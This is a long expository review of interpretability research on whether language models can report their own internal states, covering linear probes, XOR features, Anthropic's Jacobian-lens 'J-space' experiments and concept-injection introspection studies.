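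It is easy to train a model to do a task that it then fails to describe. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer without writing out their reasoning. The tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles, playing an invented game on a 4×4 board, and looking up a colour. For the colour task, the model had to find two numbers in a table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and look up the result in a second table. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction. The researchers then asked the models to justify their answers and, except for chess, to explain the rules. Another model graded the explanations.

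Both models got better at the tasks, but their explanations for chess and the invented game did not improve. The models often made up rules. They could state the sorting rule, though unreliably, and perhaps only because increasing order is the obvious guess. When the researchers replaced the subtraction with addition, the models often named the right rule, but they had done so about as often before training.

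Letting the models reason in words while they learned the invented game did not help them explain it. But the training was narrow, and long training on chess damaged the models' ability to discuss chess at all, so some of the failures may have little to do with access to internal states. The models apparently compute some properties they can't report, such as the difference between the two numbers, but the researchers trained no probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe could read those properties.

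### Exclusive-ors of unrelated features

Exclusive-ors of features are another source of properties with no name. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an online discussion that when a language model stores two features linearly, it may often store their exclusive-or linearly too, even with no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) describes an attempt to refute this claim, which Marks thought was absurd.

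Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Ordinary text gives a model no reason to compute whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains a negation" is true. But a linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B recovered this exclusive-or almost perfectly, along with every other one Marks tried. Marks accepted the result for these cases but gave two reasons why it couldn't hold equally for all features.

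One reason is that probes would stop working on new kinds of text. Code each feature as +1 or −1, and suppose the model stores *a* and its exclusive-or with *b* equally strongly. If *b* is always false in the training data, the exclusive-or always equals *a*, so a probe for *a* learns the sum of the two directions. On new data where *b* is always true, the exclusive-or is always the opposite of *a*, so the two terms cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Real probes often do better than chance on new kinds of text. A probe for truth that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable. Shah proposed that models store basic features more strongly than their combinations. Marks's data fit this, since the speaker and the negation appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, and their exclusive-or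 appeared only from the sixth onwards.

The other reason is that n features have about 2ⁿ exclusive-ors of two or more of them. A commenter proved that if every combination of feature values can occur, a hidden state needs on the order of 2^(n/2) coordinates to make all these exclusive-ors linearly decodable. LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states have 5,120 coordinates, so they could not do this perfectly for even 25 features. The bound doesn't rule out decoding the exclusive-ors of pairs, which are far fewer.

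The participants disagreed about why the model stores any exclusive-ors. Shah proposed that they are useful, because a model that stores a, b and their exclusive-or can read every yes-or-no function of the two linearly in later layers. Others thought they were a by-product. If some of the same attention heads and neurons write both features, each feature comes out slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and concluded from the results that chance in a large network was not enough to explain the exclusive-ors, but another commenter could read exclusive-ors from small networks with random weights. Someone who tried a similar experiment on a different model got over 90% on the separate features and at most 75% on the exclusive-or. A linear probe can score 75% even if the model doesn't store the exclusive-or,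 so this result is not evidence that it does.

A later toy model supports the by-product explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute "both are true" for every pair of 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which three were true at a time. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups: positive weights for both (A), for the first only (B₁), for the second only (B₂), or for neither (C). With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring noise from the other inputs, the neurons give these values:

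| First input | Second input | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | Both true: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | Exactly one true: 6.67(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network learned to compute only whether both inputs are true, but a probe can also read their exclusive-or from the same neurons if it uses larger weights. The squared weights sum to about 267, compared with 46 for reading the first input alone. Training usually favours small weights, so a probe that could use either feature will tend to use the single input, which would explain why probes often transfer to new data.

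Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that models make every exclusive-or of two properties linearly decodable. It evidently tracks whose turn it is, since its attention heads treat odd and even moves differently, and it linearly stores whether each piece belongs to the current player. But linear probes for the exclusive-or of these two properties, the piece's colour, did badly at every layer. Models apparently make many exclusive-ors of simple pairs linearly decodable, though weakly, but not others. A combination that nobody would think of asking about can therefore be linearly decodable, which counts against the idea that properties a model cannot be asked about are typically stored nonlinearly.

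### Who supplies the labels?

Researchers have to create their own labels for properties that have no name. In the cases above, they derived the labels from the rules of a game, from Bayes' rule, or by combining features that already had names. Schut and colleagues needed no labels, but only because they assumed that concepts are linear. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of the properties that a model computes and can't report, so we can't use these successes to estimate how often such properties are linear. They show that some are, but there may be many nonlinear ones that no one has looked for.

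The freedom to choose labels also makes it harder to tell whether a property is stored linearly. When a linear probe for black and white failed, Nanda and colleagues could try a different description of the same board. They give the example of a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The network stores squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and either could be the natural description. For a property such as tense, the question put to the model determines which description the probe has to match. When the model cannot be asked about a property, no question settles the description, so a researcher can keep changing it until a linear probe works, or stop too early and call the property nonlinear.

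### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can miss a property that a model fully encodes. In a 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, a small network detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. In one hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes recover seven of the features almost perfectly. For "country", a linear probe has an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, while a small nonlinear probe reaches 0.99.

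One solver first ruled out that the missing feature, country, was an "and", "or" or exclusive-or of any two others, since none of these matched it more than 51% of the time. A probe that could use squares and products of the main coordinates then reached 0.97. A single direction, close to the one for food, accounted for nearly all of that result. The network reads food from the sign of a text's coordinate along this direction, and country from the coordinate's distance to zero.

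For example, texts that mention food could lie at 1 or 3 on a line and other texts at −1 or −3, with the texts at 1 and −1 also mentioning a country. A threshold at zero separates the food texts from the rest, but no single threshold separates the country texts because they lie in the middle, like a count of 2 when counts are arranged along a line. Squaring the positions makes a threshold work, since the country texts move to 1 and the others to 9. The squared projection onto the food direction alone had an AUC of 0.98 for country.

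The puzzle's designers made this feature nonlinear on purpose, so it doesn't show how often training produces such codes by itself. The network also outputs the feature correctly, so a network can report a property that it stores nonlinearly. The solver later trained another network with a penalty whenever a linear probe could read "country" from a two-dimensional layer. That network still identified countries 95% of the time, and a nonlinear probe reached an AUC of 0.97, while a linear probe stayed at 0.52.

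The login experiment also lacks this check. The researcher trained two more linear probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases where the original probe had confused two failures with a lockout. The new probes agreed on only 34% of these cases, which the researcher took to mean that the model keeps no count at all. But the probes would also disagree if the model stored the count in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read.

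## Does a model keep what it can say in separate directions?

Linear probes have found both properties that models report and properties that they don't. A model might still store the two kinds in separate directions. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence for such a division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction that makes the model more disposed to say it, rather than choosing properties and training a probe for each.

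### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer state at that position and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians of this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the model's training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

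The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this one matrix in place of all the layers after ℓ:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the top few tokens serve as a description of the hidden state. Each token's J-lens vector is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), this vector is also the steepest direction for steering, meaning that a small change along it raises the token's score more, on average across contexts, than a change of the same size in any other direction.

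Averaging over prompts separates what a direction tends to make the model say from its effect in any one prompt. Suppose a direction stands for France. In a prompt about capitals, a small step along it raises the score of "Paris" by 0.8 and the score of "France" by 0.2. In a prompt about currencies, "euro" rises by 0.8 instead of "Paris". Over ten prompts that each use France for a different purpose, the average gain is 0.2 for "France" but only 0.08 for "Paris" and each of the other answers, so the lens labels the direction "France". Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but over prompts about a single relation, so each of their maps turns France into the answer to one question.

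The J-lens resembles two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to an earlier hidden state, in effect replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. This works near the end of the network but often fails earlier, where the model encodes concepts in different coordinates. The tuned lens trains an affine map at each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on a prompt that requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order across the layers. With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, and the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

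The tuned lens predicts "red" early because it can learn that states about Mars tend to lead to that word. The J-lens uses an average slope, which measures only how the output changes when the state changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the J-lens to the best linear readout and describes how nonlinear networks and non-Gaussian data make the two differ. For example, the average slope of the function x³ is 3 both when x follows a standard bell curve and when x is always either 1 or −1. The line that best fits the data has a slope of 3 in the first case but 1 in the second. A J-lens vector may therefore differ from the direction that a trained probe would find for the same concept.

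### The J-space

A model has many more tokens than hidden-state coordinates. Its J-lens vectors may therefore span the whole space, in which case any hidden state is a combination of them. To pick out a smaller region, Gurnee and colleagues limited the number of vectors in the combination. A layer's J-space contains every non-negative weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest vector in J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

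Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, and its J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The nearest point to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). Both points are in the J-space, but their sum is not, so the J-space isn't a vector space, as a reader of the forum post *a global workspace in language models* pointed out. With k = 2, the J-space covers the whole plane, so whether a state lies outside it depends on the limit k.

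The researchers chose 25 based on how well J-lens vectors reconstructed real hidden states. In the middle layers, adding vectors beyond about the 25th typically helped no more than adding random directions. Up to that point, the vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did. Below about layer 38 the J-space was nearly empty, and above about layer 92 it mostly contained the token the model was about to output.

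### Changing what the model says

To test whether the J-space controls reports, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They then exchanged the chosen item for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. The hidden state's coordinates along the two vectors are c = V⁺h, and the new state is

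h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ contains the same two numbers in reverse order. If the coordinates are 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", they become 1 and 5, and everything orthogonal to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model named rugby instead of soccer. Over 14 categories, swaps of this kind moved the new item from outside the model's top ten answers into the top five in 88% of trials.

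The researchers also tested representations they had found without the lens, because a direction chosen for its effect on a word should affect that word. They recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping only this part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

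Even that 5% could have come through the J-space, if later layers computed the concept from the remainder and wrote it into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers recorded the relevant J-lens coordinates in a run without a swap. They then swapped the remainder while holding those coordinates at the recorded values in every layer and position, which they call clamping, and the success rate fell to zero.

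The contrast between 59% and 5% is less striking than it looks. The researchers gave all the swaps the same magnitude, but the J-space part is naturally much shorter than the remainder, so this made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original concept vector. The J-space part may therefore contribute less in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. Part of the contrast also follows from the definitions. The split removes the J-lens vectors that best match the concept from the remainder, and these are the directions that raise the related words' scores on average. The remainder should then have little effect on those words if average slopes are a good guide to large changes in individual prompts, and the experiment shows that they are in this case.

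### Concepts the model never says

A second set of swaps is harder to explain by the way the lens works, because the concept affects the answer without appearing in it. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

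Swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider", worked best earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". The median difference was about 17% of the network's depth. The J-lens vectors for the two words might overlap, so that swapping the concept also changes the answer directly. But if the concept swap worked only for that reason, both swaps should have worked best at the same depth.

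The researchers also built probes for the unspoken concepts by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each probe as before, this time with up to 25 J-lens vectors. These vectors typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance.

| Test | Pure J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
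| Name an item (new item in the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder did much better on two-step questions, but again mostly because later layers used it to change the J-space.

A model can also use a single J-lens vector to answer different kinds of questions. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Swaps may have failed for numbers because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens.

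### Tasks that bypass the J-space

If the J-space contained all the model's information about a text, changing it should change every use of that information. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text.

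The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a readout alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it. The last task was a question about the passage's language, which means a model can answer some questions about a property without using that property's J-lens vector. The experiment has a gap, however, because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, and the model could still have taken the language from the passage's hidden states when it continued the text.

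Their next experiment closes this gap because it changed every position. It used the number of characters in a line of text, which models of this kind represent along a curve. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage with line breaks at a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one example and the model answered 46. Numbers appeared at more positions when they asked for only the first letter of the count, and the model answered "F", for "forty-six".

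They then swapped the J-lens vectors for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. This changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. Results on 11 passages followed the same pattern.

| Information | Task | In the J-lens? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
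| Language | Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly |
| Language | Say whether the language changes | Yes | Hardly |
| Line length | State the number | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Give the number's first letter | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Continue with suitable line breaks | No | Hardly |

A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position in a range of layers, but kept the vectors for any tokens the model was likely to output next. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions. It hardly fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, or finding an answer in a passage. A model can therefore report whether a review is positive with most of its J-space removed, provided that the answer word remains. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much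 less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states.

### Tense, before and after the question

The most useful result for comparing reportability with linear decodability involves ordinary properties such as tense. Before giving a model the same passage, Gurnee and colleagues asked it either for the next word or when the events took place. Choosing the next word requires using the right tense but not naming it. The model chose a suitable next word when asked for one, but the word "past" appeared in the J-lens only when the model was asked about the time of the events.

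They also built a linear probe for tense from the difference between average hidden states, and removed its J-space part. Past-tense sentences still raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. When they showed the model a present-tense sentence and told it to imagine the sentence in the past tense, "past" rose in the J-lens ranking, but the probe's score barely moved. They saw this second effect for programming language, part of speech and capital letters too, with 24 examples of each property.

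Tense is therefore linearly decodable from directions outside the J-space before anyone asks about it. The J-space contains a separate representation of the word "past", which appears when a task requires it. Bogdan and Lindsey similarly found two slots for a character's traits, only one of which the model could use to answer direct questions.

The model's reports in these experiments depended on linear directions, which fits the first half of the claim, that reportable properties are linearly decodable. But the researchers searched only for linear directions, so the experiments can't show how often reportable properties are decodable this way. They also did not find out how information enters the J-space. Once "past" is represented there in response to a question, a linear readout can find it, but the step from the tense representation to that word could be nonlinear, whereas relational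 linearity would require that step to be a single affine map.

The evidence does not support the second half, that unreportable properties tend to be nonlinear. The remainders of the concept vectors are also directions, and a swap along them can change an answer if the J-space is not held fixed. A property outside the J-space is not necessarily unreportable, since the model can report tense and line length when asked. A property can therefore become reportable or stop being reportable as the task changes, while its underlying linear representation stays the same. The second half is about properties that no question could bring into the J-space, and the researchers did not identify any.

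The researchers also looked at what the J-lens vectors usually leave out, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Even in the layer with the highest share, only about 15% of the dictionary's directions matched a small set of J-lens vectors, excluding those that just produce the next token. The rest included directions for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for the variable in a loop that counts down. These may be hard for a model to report, but the researchers didn't ask it about them, and a sparse autoencoder can only find directions, so it would miss anything the model stores in another form.

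### What the lens misses

An average slope can miss information that a model uses to answer correctly. Suppose a layer stores only two properties, a and b, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is true (their exclusive-or). Increasing a makes "yes" more likely when b is false and less likely, by the same amount, when b is true. If the two cases are equally common, the slopes cancel and neither property contributes to the J-lens vector for "yes", although later layers can compute the right answer every time. The lens would show the answer only after the model had computed it.

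Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) analyse this preference more generally in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow through the later layers and have consistent effects. They confirmed this on a small transformer and an exact Bayesian predictor, both predicting tokens from an artificial source. They take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

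Their analysis matters for another of Anthropic's results. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and concluded that the model broadcasts these vectors to many of its parts. But some of this result follows from how the lens works, because it looks for directions with large effects on later layers, and those layers should amplify such directions.

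The lens can also identify only concepts that are single tokens. It showed "black" in a transcript about blackmail, and "phot" when the unspoken concept was photosynthesis. To get directions for whole words, the researchers tried a "template lens". They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the model's hidden states at the point where the word would come next, then centred and rescaled the averages. Replacing the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. This did not work with the J-lens vectors for the first parts of the names. However, unlike the J-lens, the template lens sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed only the answer.

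A third version describes hidden states with short phrases. In Haiku 4.5, it explained an average of 31% of their variance, after rescaling to give all directions equal variance. Because of the rescaling, we can't compare this directly with the 10% limit for single tokens, but it still suggests that some of what the J-lens leaves in the remainder is easy to put into words.

The J-lens shows little in the early layers, perhaps because the model has not yet formed concepts it could talk about, or perhaps because an average slope across so many layers is a poor guide to them. One experiment suggests that the change at about layer 38 is real. Researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names and followed the result through the network without the lens. In early layers the hidden state reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 it usually settled on one country. However,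 *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens, a variant that calculates each layer's effects differently, can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers.

Even in the middle layers, some of the lens's top tokens make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content that nobody has recognised. The lens's list is also unstructured, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it without any indication of how the model relates them.

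### Reviews and replications

Anthropic asked a few outside researchers to comment before publication. One of them, an interpretability specialist, reproduced many of the results with two colleagues on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, using an average over only 25 prompts. This reviewer found the swaps of unspoken concepts convincing evidence that models store intermediate results in directions that many of their circuits share. But the reviewer regarded the J-lens as only one approximate way to find these directions. The reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and wrongly suggest others, and considered it better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so this control gave a less clear result in Qwen than in Claude.

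The same group found that the J-lens depends heavily on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for example at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". In later layers, "song" or "poem" appeared. Suppressing the phrases made the model worse at recognising the context, although the group calls this result preliminary. A model without such tokens might represent the same concept, but the J-lens would have no single token for it.

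*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), compares the J-space with the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its systems. They find several close similarities, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers while the J-space work was still changing, partly in response to those exchanges. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

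Lenses for other open models soon followed. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses public lenses for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. In the most extensive rerun, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated eleven groups of experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and on two smaller models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Their main results for Qwen were close to Anthropic's.

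| Swap experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item (new item in the top five) | 88% | 69% |
| Two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 54–70% | 52% |
| Same concept in several functions (new answer ranked first) | 40% | 42% |

In the two smaller models, the naming swap worked 80% and 98% of the time, so the effect doesn't require a model as large as Claude.

The language experiment gave different results in Qwen and Claude. Wang and Reid measured how often the name of a passage's language appeared in Qwen's J-lens, and found it only when the task required the language. In Claude, the name appeared in every task, and only its influence on the answer varied. Both results fit the idea that reports depend on the J-space, but they differ on whether a property's name enters it when the task doesn't require that property.

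Other experiments failed. Qwen scored only 0.09 on the line-length test, which gives no clear sign that the count enters the J-space on demand, and it did not report concepts that the researchers had injected into its hidden states. When Qwen read lists of words, the lens could recover fewer than one at a time, and a different way of reading the J-space recovered about two. In Claude, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at once, which Wang and Reid treat as 25 words when they compare the models. When the words were unrelated, Gurnee and colleagues could recover only about six from all the middle layers together, and one or two from a single layer.

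Wang and Reid attribute some of these failures to the fact that the lens measures effects on the output. They argue that it therefore can't detect a concept that the model is holding but not currently using to choose the next token. This seems too strong. Researchers calculate the lens in advance from other prompts, so it should still show a concept that the model stores in the concept's usual direction, even if the concept has no effect at that moment. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting, "orange" ranked first in the J-lens in several layers partway through the word "crookedly". Wang and Reid found a weaker version of the same effect in Qwen, where the score for such a concept was 0.38 with an instruction to focus on it and 0.07 without one.

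## Do a model's reports about its own internal state match linear probes?

Researchers can't check a model's report of its own confidence by reading the text, as they can with its report of a sentence's tense, because confidence is a property of the model's own processing. They therefore lack independent labels for training a confidence probe. A plausible report may also be a guess from context. For example, a model that says it is unsure about an olympiad problem may only be repeating what people usually say about such problems.

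*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must change when the internal state changes. The state must also influence the report internally, which excludes a model that reads its own odd answers and infers that something is wrong. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely express the state. A model could fail this last condition if a researcher strengthened the direction for "love" and asked the model what it was thinking about. It might start with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then add "love" only because that word had become more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this condition.

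### Injecting a concept

Lindsey solved the problem of labels by creating the internal state. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey calculated a concept vector from a Claude model's hidden states, as Gurnee and colleagues later did in their J-space experiments. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to its hidden states. To succeed, the model had to say it detected a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

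At the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions did not change "no" answers to "yes", which is evidence against a general tendency to agree. Another version of the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming detection, but it still detected 18% of injections.

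An injected concept is linear by construction. Adding αv to a hidden state raises the score of a probe with weights v by α|v|², so the probe will find the concept if this shift is large compared with the score's ordinary variation. The experiment therefore can't show that reportable states tend to be linear, but it does show that a concept can be present in linear form and usually go unreported.

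### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported detection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

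When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, the models sometimes name the right concept because the injection makes them more likely to say that word, as in the "love" example.

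Their controls also reveal a bias that simple unrelated questions miss. At many layers, the models agreed that *another* model had received an injection as often as they reported one in themselves. Even at a layer where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect at that layer.

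*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. The researchers added trials in which they changed no hidden states but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labelled these trials as injections. The models still failed to separate the two cases when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

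### A nonlinear detector

Whether a researcher has injected *any* concept is a different property from whether the concept is "bread", and it need not be linear. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injections of 500 concepts. They injected the difference between two concepts' vectors in both directions, as v and as −v. Among pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both directions triggered detection 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% among pairs that it rarely detected.

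A single linear detector can't produce this result. Suppose it reports an injection for a state x when w·x exceeds a threshold t, and doesn't report one for the unaltered state h. If it reported an injection for both h + v and h − v, then w·h + w·v and w·h − w·v would both exceed t. Their average, w·h, would then exceed t as well, so the detector would also report an injection for h.

In a second test, Macar and colleagues found the direction that best captured the average difference between detected and undetected concepts, then swapped the two groups' components along it. Detection of the previously detected concepts fell from 66% to 39%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it nearly as much, to 44%. Here too, one direction carries part of the signal, and other directions carry much of the rest.

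They traced detection of an injected vector to two stages. In the layers just after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to many different vectors. These suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The model can thus report that a vector was injected, but one linear probe at the injected layer would partly miss this property.

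Training after the initial next-token stage determines whether a model can make these reports. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the OLMo-3.1-32B series, false alarms disappeared only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers did not help. Shuffling which answer in each pair was labelled better nearly eliminated the benefit, so the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter.

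Later training can also suppress reports. Removing the direction that controls refusals in Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald also saw signs of suppression in their models. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in late layers. Because the output matrix is a linear readout, the evidence was linearly decodable even when the models denied the injection.

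### Probes and answers on the same trials

A simpler task allows a direct comparison between a model's reports and a trained linear probe. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They applied the probe to the hidden state from which the model was about to answer.

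After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model's reports were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the reports 89.6%. The reports became much more accurate while the probe's accuracy hardly changed, so reportability did not predict linear decodability in this experiment. Unlike the model, the probe had 288 labelled trials to learn from, which may explain some of the early gap.

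The probe scored 37.2% even in a network with random weights, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. Attention passes some information about the altered sentence to later tokens without any training. The injected vector was also four times as long as a typical hidden state. When Rubin and colleagues injected it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%, so a failed report at one layer is weak evidence that a model can't report such changes.

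*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a more complete failure in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. When asked whether someone had altered their computation, the models did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of real and sham interventions. Linear probes detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models with carefully calibrated interventions. After fine-tuning on the task, a model classified all 200 test trials correctly, including injections along directions it had not seen. The information was therefore available, but the original models did not use it in their answers.

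One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, so its answers alone could not reveal whether an intervention was real. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower after real interventions, with an AUC of 0.647.

### Asking for a number

A model might report its ordinary states better than artificially injected ones. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested this with four states defined by linear probes: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They found each probe's direction by having a model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be bored or to be interested, and subtracting the average hidden state under one instruction from the average under the other. The names are labels for these directions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

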